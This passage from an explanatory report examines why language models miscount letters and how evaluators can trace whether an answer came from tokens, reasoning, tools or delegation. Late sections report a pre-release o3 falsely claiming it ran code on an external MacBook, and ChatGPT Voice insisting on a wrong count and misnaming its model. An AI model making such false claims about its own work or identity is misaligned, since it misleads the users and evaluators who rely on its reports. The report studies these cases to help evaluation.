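The researchers converted the model in two stages. They first froze the main network and used 9.8 billion tokens' worth of text to train the new parts to imitate the original model. The new parts learned to place boundaries where Olmo's tokenizer would, to produce similar activity in the first four layers of the main network, and to give the same text similar probabilities. The researchers then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, which let the main network learn to use the new information. They estimate that the conversion used less than 1% of a typical budget for training a model from scratch.

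The training data also included about 75 million tokens of exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words. They were modelled on CUTE, the character benchmark on which the researchers later tested Bolmo, but used different words. To separate the effect of this training from the effect of bytes, they also trained the original Olmo 3 on the same data for 39.3 billion tokens. These are the scores in per cent:

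| Test | Original Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with further training | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE (characters, English) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE (characters, several languages) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Questions with written answers | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

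Further training alone (the middle column) raised the CUTE score by 16.0 percentage points, so only 5.7 points of the total 21.7-point gain can be due to the conversion to bytes. Without that column, the whole gain would appear to come from bytes. On EXECUTE, the conversion accounts for 2.4 of the 16.5 points. The 5.7 and 2.4 points may slightly overstate the benefit of bytes, since Bolmo's new parts also had the first stage of training.

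The comparison supports both sides of the dispute. Bolmo did better than a token-based model with nearly the same training, so tokenization makes a difference. But practice with letters made a much bigger difference and required only 0.04% of the training data. Minixhofer and colleagues also observed that without the exercises, byte-level models did not learn these skills from their short training, even though they received the letters.

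Most of Bolmo's losses on general tests also come from the further training, not from the use of bytes. In mathematics, for example, Olmo 3 dropped from 55.3% to 49.8% after training on the new data, while Bolmo scored 48.9%. Bolmo did better on code, however, mainly because it was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, although it often did worse on a single attempt.

Bolmo is an imperfect test of a model without tokens. It still uses the old token vectors, adding to each byte the vector of the longest token that ends there. Its patches also approximate the old segmentation, and its main network was trained mostly on tokens. A model trained on bytes from the start might behave differently.

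### Errors that remain without tokens

Byte-level models make many mistakes with characters. Bolmo 7B got more than a fifth of the CUTE questions wrong. Three byte-level models of similar size, all trained from scratch, did worse than the original Olmo 3, which scored 56.9%. EvaByte scored 50.8%, BLT 52.3% and TFree-Hat 54.2%.

The results for smaller models are more varied:

| Model | Input | CUTE score (%) |
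|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 1B | Bytes | 60.0 |
| BLT 1B | Bytes | 37.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Tokens | 27.5 |
| H-Net XL, two-stage | Bytes | 24.2 |
| H-Net XL, one-stage | Bytes | 17.4 |

These comparisons are much less controlled than the one between Bolmo and the further-trained Olmo. Minixhofer and colleagues think that Olmo 3 probably trained on far more text than the other byte-level models and so had more chances to learn spellings. BLT 1B also has 4.5 billion parameters in total, despite its name. The designs differ too. For example, the model in *From Bytes to Ideas* groups bytes into words, then pairs of words, then groups of up to four words. The scores still show that a model can receive every letter and be bad at working with them.

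This seems to conflict with *Byte Language Models*, in which byte-level models rebuilt every ordinary word from its separated letters. But joining letters is mostly copying for a byte-level model, whereas CUTE also includes swapping, deleting and replacing letters. Byte-level models probably have the greatest advantage when a task requires little more than access to the letters.

Few evaluators can afford to convert the model they are testing, and nobody outside the developer can convert a closed one. Evaluators can still test Bolmo and Olmo 3 on their own questions, since both are public, but a fair comparison also requires an Olmo with the same further training. For a closed model, the only practical tests are usually adding separators and, if the developer offers it, fine-tuning. For an open model, probes of its internal activity can also help show whether it has information about the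 letters.

The table lists the results an evaluator might get and the cause each one suggests. More than one can apply to the same model.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Separating the letters helps, but adding separators elsewhere doesn't | Tokens hide the letters |
| Separating the letters helps much more when the model keeps a written count | Tokens hide the letters, and direct counting is also limited |
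| The model miscounts even short lists of separate words | Counting |
| Fine-tuning on one letter also improves counting of other letters | The model had information about letters but didn't use it well |
| Practice with letters helps a model with tokens as much as a byte-level one | Lack of practice |
| A byte-level model does better than a matching model with tokens after the same training | Tokenization |
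| A byte-level model makes the same mistakes as a matching model with tokens | Something other than tokenization |

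## Looking for knowledge the model has but does not state

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacked the information it needed. When Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's, it also made far fewer mistakes with m's, so it probably already had usable information about m's. To answer directly, a model has to work out the count, carry it to the point where it writes the answer, and give it more weight than any competing answer. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong number. Researchers with access to a model's internals have tried to find out which step fails.

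### Probes and activation patching

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers at every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from these numbers. To build one for letter counts, a researcher runs the model on thousands of words, records the activity at one layer and one token, and trains the classifier to predict the number of r's in each word. If the probe also does well on new words, the activity contains information about the number of r's.

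Activation patching tests whether activity at a particular place in the model affects its answer. For example, a researcher runs the model on the prompts "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is", whose answers are 1 and 2. The researcher then runs the "ada" prompt again, replacing the activity at one place with the activity from the "apple" run. If the model's answer shifts towards 1, the activity at that place matters. If the model's preference for 1 scores 3 on the "apple" prompt and −1 on the "ada" prompt, and patching raises the second score to 1, the patch has restored 2 of the 4 points between the two runs, or 50%. A negative percentage means that the patch moved the model's preference further from 1.

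The two methods answer different questions, and their results can disagree:

| A probe can read the quantity | Patching changes the answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The information is present and probably used |
| Yes | No | The information is present but not used at that place |
| No | Yes | The activity matters, but the probe can't read the quantity from it |
| No | No | No sign of the information at that place |

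*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching can disagree in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but patching that activity had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the quantity or, if the probe is powerful enough, exploit noise. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relies on have little influence on the model's behaviour. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output far more often than removing the same number that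 only the probe relied on.

### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applied both methods to letter counting in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answers to the 10,000 questions were balanced among 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to give the count as its next token, without writing out any reasoning first. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

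Probes did much better. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words that were not in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes reading the count within single tokens were over 90% accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the model has to combine the counts from several tokens, accuracy was still above 80%. At the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, it was below 80% in every layer. The probes could often read the correct count even when the model answered incorrectly.

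This comparison favors the probes, because each one was trained on thousands of labelled examples for a single letter. Testing on new words prevents a probe from succeeding by memorizing whole words, but the new words can share tokens with the training words. If many words end in the token "ness", for example, a probe can learn that they contain at least two s's without the model having counted anything. The researchers decided against a control task, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels to show how much it can learn by itself. They argue that testing on new words makes one unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out partial clues from shared tokens.

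The researchers' main claim is that late layers suppress the correct answer. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which turns the activity at a middle layer directly into output probabilities, as though the model had stopped there. In about 100 cases where the model was wrong, they tracked the gap in probability between its eventual answer and the correct one. Parts of the last two layers in Qwen2.5-3B widened the gap by about 21 percentage points in total, and one part of the last layer in Llama 3.2 3B widened it by about 7.5 percentage points. They conclude that these parts override the correct count with a default, which for Qwen is usually 1.

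The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. The gap widens whenever the wrong answer gains probability, and the gap had to be positive by the end because the researchers looked only at wrong answers. The result shows where the model commits to its wrong answer, but the correct answer may never have been more probable. Patching added only modest support. One component in Qwen's last layer reduced the preference for the correct answer by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

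The researchers also argue that scale doesn't solve the problem, but their largest model had 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 89.5% at counting letters on CharBench, so their results may not hold for frontier models.

### Trying to bring the right answer out

If one part of the network suppresses the right answer, removing that part should improve the output. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested this on lists of one repeated word. Llama 3.2 1B counted 8 words in a list of ten "apple"s. Removing the block that introduced the 8 changed some answers to 16 on longer lists, but never produced the correct count.

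Llama 3.2 3B gave clearer evidence of suppression. The logit lens showed the correct answer, 10, ahead near the end of the network, until a late block replaced it with 14. When Venkatesh replaced that block's output with its average on lists of different words, the model answered 11 for both ten-word and eleven-word lists. However, the probes in this study were trained on only 13 prompts, which differed only in the number of repeats, so they may have detected prompt length instead of a count.

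Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, how many words were in lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model was wrong, a probe still recovered the true number 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Qwen2.5-32B was right every time for lists of ten common words but only 5% of the time for lists of eleven, which it tended to count as 12.

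They also tried to correct Qwen2.5-32B by reversing and halving the output of a late block, but this fixed 84 wrong answers and broke 182 right ones. The same change had almost no effect on Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar mistakes. So even when a probe can read the right number from a model, the model may have no single faulty part to remove.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes instead that the model stores the count in a form that its output layer doesn't read. When Qwen3-8B had to choose a digit from 1 to 9, it counted letters correctly 49.3% of the time, while a probe reached 96.8%. Retraining only the output weights for the nine digits raised the model's accuracy to 98.0%. This evidence is not fully independent of the probe result, because the retrained weights, much like a probe, are a simple classifier reading the model's activity.

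On a harder task, counting the things mentioned in a passage, the model with retrained weights scored 60.7% when it could only choose a digit and 0% when it could write anything. Light fine-tuning of earlier parts of the network worked better, reaching 83.1% on a mixture of counting tasks when the model could write anything. Garcia infers from this that the model also has to learn to route the count to the output. But training can teach a new skill as well as reveal an existing one, so a large gain doesn't prove that the model was close to answering correctly before.

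### How a model knows when a line is full

The best evidence that a model uses a character count comes from predicting line breaks, a task where nobody asks for the count. Emails, source code and old documents often break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to know how many characters are on the current line, although it receives only tokens.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters with the space, so the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new one. The calculation goes roughly like this:

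1. The vector for each token contains information about how many characters the token has.
2. Components in the first two layers add these up. They start from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
3. At each earlier line break, the model stores the length of the line that ended there, which indicates the width of the text.
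4. Other components compare the current count with the width to estimate how many characters remain.
5. Near the end of the network, the model compares this with the length of the word it expects next, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

The model's activity for counts from 1 to 150 follows a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than a straight line. This keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing very large values. The curve also makes the comparison in step 4 easier. A component can rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and it then responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. Several such components respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a finer estimate than any one alone.

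A probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the character count, and Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses that count. Removing the six dimensions that contain it harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. These experiments give much stronger evidence that the model uses the count than a probe alone would.

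The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to find a way to disrupt it. Some of the counting components respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the example interfered with the prediction of a line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

### A similar count in Llama

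*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. A probe accounted for 86% of the variation in the character count. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They then trained the model to make the curve more regular, without ever training it on where lines should break. These are the average distances between the model's first predicted break and the correct width:

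| Model | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 4.6 |
| Trained only to make the curve more regular | 7.3 |
| Original, with the curve patched in from either trained model | 12.9 |

Training on the curve alone nearly halved the error (third row), which is good evidence that the curve is connected to the skill. With at least five earlier lines to learn from, this method came within about 0.4 characters of ordinary training. But a cleaner count doesn't help much by itself (last row), so training must also have changed something outside the curve.

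### Can a model report a count it keeps for something else?

Counting the characters in a line differs from counting the r's in a word because the line count covers all characters and is approximate. Probes for the line count in Haiku were typically off by about five characters, which often doesn't matter for a line of 80 characters but would make a count useless for "strawberry". A model may also be able to use a count to decide when to stop without being able to state it as a number.

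Some evidence suggests that models reuse these counts. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B that tracks how much of a target length remains. The model uses it when writing a sentence with a set number of words, and it is also active in DNA sequences, tables and haiku. But all of these tasks involve reaching an end point, and none requires the model to report a count.

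The "@@" trick gives the most direct evidence about how Haiku answers questions. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, inserting "@@" changed its answer. Haiku therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms when asked explicitly about length. This doesn't show that it can give an exact count or find a particular letter.

### What to do without access to the internals

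Most evaluators of commercial models can't use probes or patching, but they can still look for signs of information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. The easiest sign to check is the pattern of wrong answers. A table comparing the true counts with the model's answers shows whether the model has a default, such as always answering 1 or giving mostly even numbers. If the answers are the same whatever the word, they reveal very little about what information the model has.

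Changing the format can bring out a right answer. Llama 3.2 3B counted ten "apple"s correctly when Venkatesh separated them with commas, new lines or vertical bars instead of spaces. Two of four rewordings also worked. None of the separators helped Llama 3.2 1B. A tester can also ask a question that doesn't need a number, such as whether "cinnamon" or "sentence" has more n's. The words should be the same length so that the model can't just pick the longer one. The test also needs many pairs, because half of all guesses will be right.

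Some developers provide the probabilities of possible answers, which can show whether the model nearly chose the right one. When Qwen2.5-32B miscounted eleven items, Ait Hou and colleagues found that, after a first digit of 1, it assigned a probability of 88.5% to a second digit of 2 and 11.1% to the correct 1. A high rank alone can mislead, because a model that always ranks 1 first, 2 second and 3 third when counting r's will put the right answer second for every word with two r's. A better test is whether the probability of 3 is higher for words with three r's than for other words. Without access to probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by asking the same question many times with random sampling switched on.

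Asking the model to write out the items first is the most effective method. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B to at least 97% on the lists that Ait Hou and colleagues tested. But the written items give the model new text to work from, so success doesn't prove that it had the count before writing them.

If all these methods fail, the model may still have the information. Even with full access to Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first with probes and patching because they were looking for the wrong quantities. An evaluator should therefore report that the model didn't give the right answer under the conditions tested, and list those conditions, rather than conclude that it lacks the information.

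## Finding out how a system reached its answer

A system can correctly count the r's in "strawberry" by any of the five routes, so the route can't be identified from the answer alone. An evaluator has to examine other evidence, such as the token count or the tool log, or change something that should affect only one route and ask again.

| Route | How it can hide a gap | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
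| Recall | The model repeats a count it learned for a famous word | Altered, invented or less famous words |
| Direct computation | A guess happens to be right | Many words with different true counts |
| Written reasoning | The model spells the word out, perhaps out of the user's sight | The token count, and a second run with reasoning off |
| Tool call | A program does the counting | The tool log, and a second run without tools |
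| Delegation | Another model supplies the answer | Usually only what the provider discloses |

### Altered spellings

In 2025, users of Google's developer forum asked several models how many r's are in "strawberrry", a misspelling with four r's instead of three. In the thread, *How many rs in strawberrry*, all four Gemini 2.0 models answered three, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini answered four and gave the correct positions.

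One forum user suspected overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the famous question too well. The replies suggest a slightly different problem, in which the models replace the spelling in the question with the usual one. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered three for "strawberry" without mentioning that it had changed the spelling. The Gemini model with written reasoning spelled the word out, but as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, so it counted correctly in the wrong word. Familiarity can therefore cause a wrong answer even when the model spells the word out first.

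Another test in the thread is evidence against pure recall. The model, which the user didn't name, said there were three r's in "strawberrry" but correctly gave two for "strawbery" and five for "strawberrrry". A model that only repeated a memorized "three" would have got all of these wrong. The tested model may have treated a single extra r as a typing error and four r's in a row as deliberate.

Altering a word's spelling is a good way to catch an answer that depends on the familiar word, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled a memorized count or corrected the typo before counting. Asking the model to write the word back in a separate conversation helps to tell these apart. Less famous words avoid the problem because there is no typo to correct. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview kept suggesting there were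 P's in "Google". If a system is right about "strawberry" but wrong about many similar words, it probably recalled the answer for "strawberry".

A model could also recall a wrong answer, because many posts online quote chatbots saying that "strawberry" has two r's. In December 2025, Gülen reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT answered two for both "strawberry" and "raspberry". Gülen's explanation, which is a guess, is that the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into st + raw + berry, so only two of the tokens contain an r. Microsoft's Copilot answered three, and Gülen notes that the chatbots that got it right can run on OpenAI's models. Gülen doesn't record whether reasoning was on or whether ChatGPT had tools, so we can no longer work out how it reached its answers.

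### Token counts and tool logs

An evaluator can detect written reasoning by checking the number of output tokens. The answer "3" takes only a few tokens, so if the provider bills for 150, the model wrote something else as well. The evaluator can then switch reasoning off and ask for direct answers. If accuracy is lower across many test words, the model was relying on its reasoning.

Some models no longer allow this test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, launched in November 2026, have "always-on adaptive thinking". Each model adjusts how much it reasons, and customers can't turn reasoning off. An evaluator can still pick out the answers that used no reasoning tokens, but the questions behind them may be the easiest ones, in which case the accuracy of those answers would overstate how accurately the model answers without reasoning.

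The text of the reasoning is also harder to get. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, reports that newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers provide only a summary. Summaries can get details wrong. When o3-mini correctly counted the r's in "strawberrry", the summary that the forum user copied from ChatGPT described reasoning about "strawberry".

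The route can also change when the user hasn't changed any settings. According to 9to5Mac, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began selecting either a quick answer or deeper reasoning depending on the request. Two people who ask almost the same question may therefore be testing different modes.

An evaluator with access to the log can more easily detect whether a system ran code. A developer who uses a model through its API (the interface for programs) decides which of the available tools to offer it and can normally see each call. The developer can then run the question again without the tools to see whether the answer depended on them. In the "strawberrry" thread, one user recommended turning on code execution to get the right answer every time. Another replied that this was cheating, because a function would do the counting. An evaluator who doesn't record the use of code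 will credit the model with the function's accuracy, whether or not using it is cheating.

### The e's in "seventeen"

Delegation is the hardest route to detect from outside, because the user hears or reads a single reply no matter which model produced it. A widely shared video from September 2026 shows how this can mislead people even when the answer is wrong.

OpenAI introduced a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, in July. It can listen and speak at the same time, and it handles the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how it can also pass questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work to a stronger model "behind the scenes". At launch, that model was GPT-5.5. On launch day, a content creator known as Husk asked the new voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It said two, according to Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat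 This TikToker*, but the word has four.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* state that a September 9 update let Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, and that users could choose the model with the same controls as in text chat. Four days later Husk posted a new video with the same question, which Landymore (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. ChatGPT told Husk that its underlying model was GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model there was. It said "seventeen" had three e's, then spelled the word aloud with all four and repeated that there were three. Husk corrected it several times. At one point it seemed to give in, but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said no, there were still three.

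An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that Voice was still using GPT-Live-1, which could delegate to more powerful models but had not done so in the video. Husk asked why the model wouldn't delegate when a user was telling it to check its answer, which the employee called a "good point".

The video is good evidence about the product. On this occasion, ChatGPT Voice got an easy question wrong, stuck to its answer and misidentified the model that was speaking, while a stronger model was available but unused. Deciding when to delegate is part of the system, and that part failed here. It may be especially likely to fail on questions like this one. If a voice model delegates questions that seem hard, it will tend to answer letter-counting questions itself, because capability gaps occur on tasks that seem easy.

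The video is poor evidence about tokenization. By the time ChatGPT repeated its answer, it had recited every letter, so access to the spelling was no longer the obstacle. It either miscounted the letters or stuck with its earlier answer. The video also doesn't show how often Voice fails, because Husk is known for videos of such failures.

If the employee was right, GPT-6 never received the question, so the video shows nothing about it. The only public evidence for this is the employee's statement, though it fits OpenAI's description of how Voice works. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-6 can count the e's in "seventeen" should select it in text chat and ask several times, ideally while controlling its reasoning settings and access to tools.

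The same confusion can make a model look better than it is. Had GPT-Live-1 passed the question on and read out "four", a viewer would have credited the voice model. Published scores have this problem too. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* system card, a safety report that accompanies the release, says that its evaluations measure the voice models with delegation, to match the way people use them. That is a sensible way to judge the product's safety, but it means the results describe a pair of models. The launch announcement reports that GPT-Live-1 did much better than the previous voice mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and a footnote adds that GPT-5.5 was working in the background. Readers can't tell from those results how many of the questions GPT-Live-1 could have answered alone.

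Users could hardly have guessed any of this. In April 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that many people would expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one, but ChatGPT's voice mode then ran on a much older and weaker model. Delegation can be visible, though. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* notes describe an "advisor tool" that lets one model consult another. Developers can limit how much the advisor writes, and because they add the tool to the request explicitly, an evaluator can also leave it out and compare the results.

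### Instructions that patch a gap

A system prompt is text that the provider or developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can change how the model reaches its answer by telling it to write out intermediate steps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, which publishes the prompts for the company's apps, has two examples.

The November 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 stated that Claude could count words, letters and characters accurately only if it wrote a number tag after each one. It instructed Claude to do this for small counts and, for long texts, to tell the user that it could give only an approximate number without tagging each item. The February 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 dropped the statement about accuracy but kept the method. It instructed Claude to think step by step, number each item and answer only after finishing the count.

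The prompt for Sonnet 3.5 also included a warning that Claude sometimes overlooked small changes to well-known puzzles, much the same mistake as reading "strawberrry" as "strawberry". The prompt for its successor included an instruction to quote every condition of a classic puzzle word for word before solving it, to check that the puzzle wasn't a new variant.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. Published prompts are therefore useful to evaluators, because they point to weaknesses that ordinary use of the app may not reveal. Anthropic published this prompt, but someone who saw Claude count correctly in the app would have had to look it up to learn that the company had told Claude how to count.

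Anthropic notes that updates to these prompts don't apply to its API, so the same model could number the letters in the app but answer immediately through the API. Comparing the two is a quick first check, but the app may differ in other ways, such as its tools. A better test uses the API for both conditions and adds only the sentence about counting to one. If the sentence raises accuracy, the model had the skills it needed but didn't use them without the instruction.

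The instruction to count step by step disappeared with Claude 4. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* calls lines like this one "hotfixes", and a hotfix is no longer needed once training has fixed the problem. Anthropic may have trained the new model to count step by step without being told, though its page doesn't explain the change. If so, the model still uses the same method, but because of its training rather than its system prompt. A missing instruction is therefore not evidence that a model has become better at counting directly.

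### Claims of having run code

Asking a system how it got its answer can produce a false account. In 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research company, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code but claimed that it had. When the user questioned its made-up results, the model defended them and claimed to have used an external MacBook for its computations, as Futurism reported.

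The released version of o3 did have Python and other tools, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. If it told a user "I ran this in Python," that might have been true, but the user couldn't tell from the claim alone. Such a claim is evidence only to the extent that the model makes it more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a model claims to have run code in 90% of the cases where it did and 60% of those where it didn't. If the two cases are equally common, the claim raises the probability that the model ran code only from 50% to 60%, whereas a tool log would show whether it did.

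A model's account of how it reached an answer is likely to be unreliable. Models generate explanations as they generate all other text, by producing what fits the context. People who report a precise figure often say they calculated it, so a model's explanation may include the same claim even if the model did no calculation. The model also has no record of its internal processing to draw on. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school but had used a different one.

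A model's knowledge of the product around it is also second-hand. In its prompt for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic told Claude that its knowledge of itself was limited to the prompt and public information. Reliance on second-hand information may also explain why ChatGPT Voice named GPT-6. OpenAI had just made GPT-6 available to it for delegation, so instructions that mentioned GPT-6 could have led GPT-Live-1 to describe itself as GPT-6. OpenAI hasn't explained the error, so this is speculation.

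A model's self-description can still suggest what to check. Willison noticed that the earlier voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which pointed to a model from the time of GPT-4o. An evaluator can test such a claim by asking about later events without web search available. Developers can also try to train models to describe themselves better. In August 2026, less than a month before the second "seventeen" video, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", in the Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave.

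### What it means to hide a gap

The claim that a system "hides" a weakness can describe at least three situations. None of them requires intent, even though the word "hides" suggests it.

A product's design can hide a gap, for example when a voice model passes hard questions to a stronger model or a system prompt tells the model to number each letter. Developers do these things to get better answers, and hiding the gap is a side effect. Training can also hide a gap if the model has seen a famous example too often. Dellinger asks whether models that answer the "strawberry" question correctly really know the answer or were trained to prevent embarrassment. A model could also have learned the answer without a deliberate fix, because ordinary web text now contains the question and its answer many times.

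False statements can also hide a gap, though intent is harder to judge here. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believes, then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. By this standard, a wrong answer isn't a lie unless the model believes the right one. ChatGPT recited four e's, but that doesn't show it had counted four. It also wasn't under pressure to say three, since Husk was pushing the other way. To apply the test, an evaluator would have to establish that ChatGPT reliably answers four in a neutral setting.

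Some researchers see intent to deceive in similar cases. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the output of a piece of code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that difficult requests of this kind frequently reveal deliberate deception in a model's written reasoning. They also offer alternative hypotheses, and accept that in models without written reasoning it can be unclear whether the cause is deception, hallucination or sycophancy. A false claim of having run code misleads an evaluator about how the model reached its answer, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust the model in other situations, and that decision requires evidence about what the model knew when it made the claim.

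### A checklist for one surprising answer

The same steps work for surprisingly good and surprisingly bad answers. The early steps take little effort and preserve evidence that may disappear when the provider updates the product. For example, OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-Live-1.1, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

1. Save the exact prompt and the full reply, with the date, the product, the selected model and all the settings. For speech, keep the recording.
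2. Ask the same question at least ten times, each in a new conversation. If the answers vary, one reply says little about what the system can do.
3. Look for tool calls in the log, and read the provider's documentation for any mention of routing or delegation. If the product can delegate and doesn't show when it does, attribute the answer to the system.
4. Compare the number of tokens used with the length of the visible reply, to see whether the model reasoned first.
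5. Read the system prompt if the provider publishes it, and look for instructions about this kind of task.
6. Change the word. Try an altered spelling, several less famous words of similar length and some invented ones, with a range of correct answers. Ask separately for each word to be spelled back.
7. If the model is available through an API, ask again with no tools, no system prompt and as little reasoning as it allows, and request only the answer. Then restore one component at a time until the original result returns.
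8. Treat the model's own explanation as a lead to check against the steps above.
9. Record the route as confirmed, likely or unknown, and note which piece of evidence supports it.

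## Measuring how much tools and scaffolds contribute

A log can show that a system ran code before it answered, but the model might have reached the same answer without the code, by spelling the word out or answering directly. To measure what a tool adds, an evaluator has to run the same questions with and without it. A comparison that removes one component and keeps everything else the same is called an ablation.

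Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that coding agents are commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems. A single score for the whole system is enough for someone deciding whether to use it, but an evaluator needs more runs to measure how much of the performance comes from the model.

### Running an ablation

A basic ablation for tools has four conditions:

| Condition | Reasoning | Tools |
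|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Off | Withheld |
| Reasoning | Fixed budget | Withheld |
| Tools permitted | Same budget | Available, and the model decides whether to use them |
| Tools required | Same budget | Available, and the model must use one at least once |

The gap between the first two scores measures what reasoning adds, and the gap between the second and third measures what access to tools adds. The last condition tests how well the model chooses when to use tools. If the model scores higher with tools required than with tools permitted, it has been skipping useful calls, and if it scores lower, some of the forced calls are hurting its performance.

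The items, model version, number of attempts and scoring should be identical in every condition. The reasoning budget needs particular care, because a script is also text that the model writes before answering, so the conditions with tools may give it extra room to reason. An evaluator should therefore record the total number of output tokens in each condition.

The log should record whether the model called a tool on each item, what it sent and what it got back. If a tool was available but the model didn't use it, any change in the answer comes from chance or from the different prompt. Such changes can be frequent. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images, first with a prompt that forbade tools and then with one that allowed them. Among the questions that a model called CodeV answered correctly the first time and answered without a tool the second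 time, it got only 71% right again.

Logs also help explain why a tool failed to help. For example, if a model misspells a word in its code, the program will correctly count the letters in the misspelled word. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that use tools to act on information in pictures. In 53% of the failures, the model misread an image but otherwise took the correct steps.

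Comparing the items where the model called a tool with those where it didn't is not a reliable substitute for the separate runs. A model may use tools mainly on hard items, which would make a helpful tool look harmful.

### Items gained and items lost

In an invented example, a model solves 90 of 100 items with tools and 60 without them, including 55 that it solves both ways.

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools | Total |
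|---|---|---|---|
| Right with tools | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Wrong with tools | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With tools, the model solved 35 items that it failed without them and failed 5 that it solved without them, a net gain of 30. It would have had these same totals with and without tools if it had gained 30 items and lost none, or gained 40 and lost 10, so the comparison has to be item by item. Of the 90 items it solved with tools, the model also solved 55 (61%) without them.

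Some gains and losses will be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 items, whether or not it has tools. If it tries each item once in each condition, it will on average solve five only with tools and five only without, even though the tools have no effect. Chance inflates gains and losses equally on average, so the net figure isn't biased, but all five losses in the invented example could be noise. The net gain of 30 has a margin of error of about 11 points. Several attempts per item would show more clearly which items the tools affect.

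### Success with tools and success because of them

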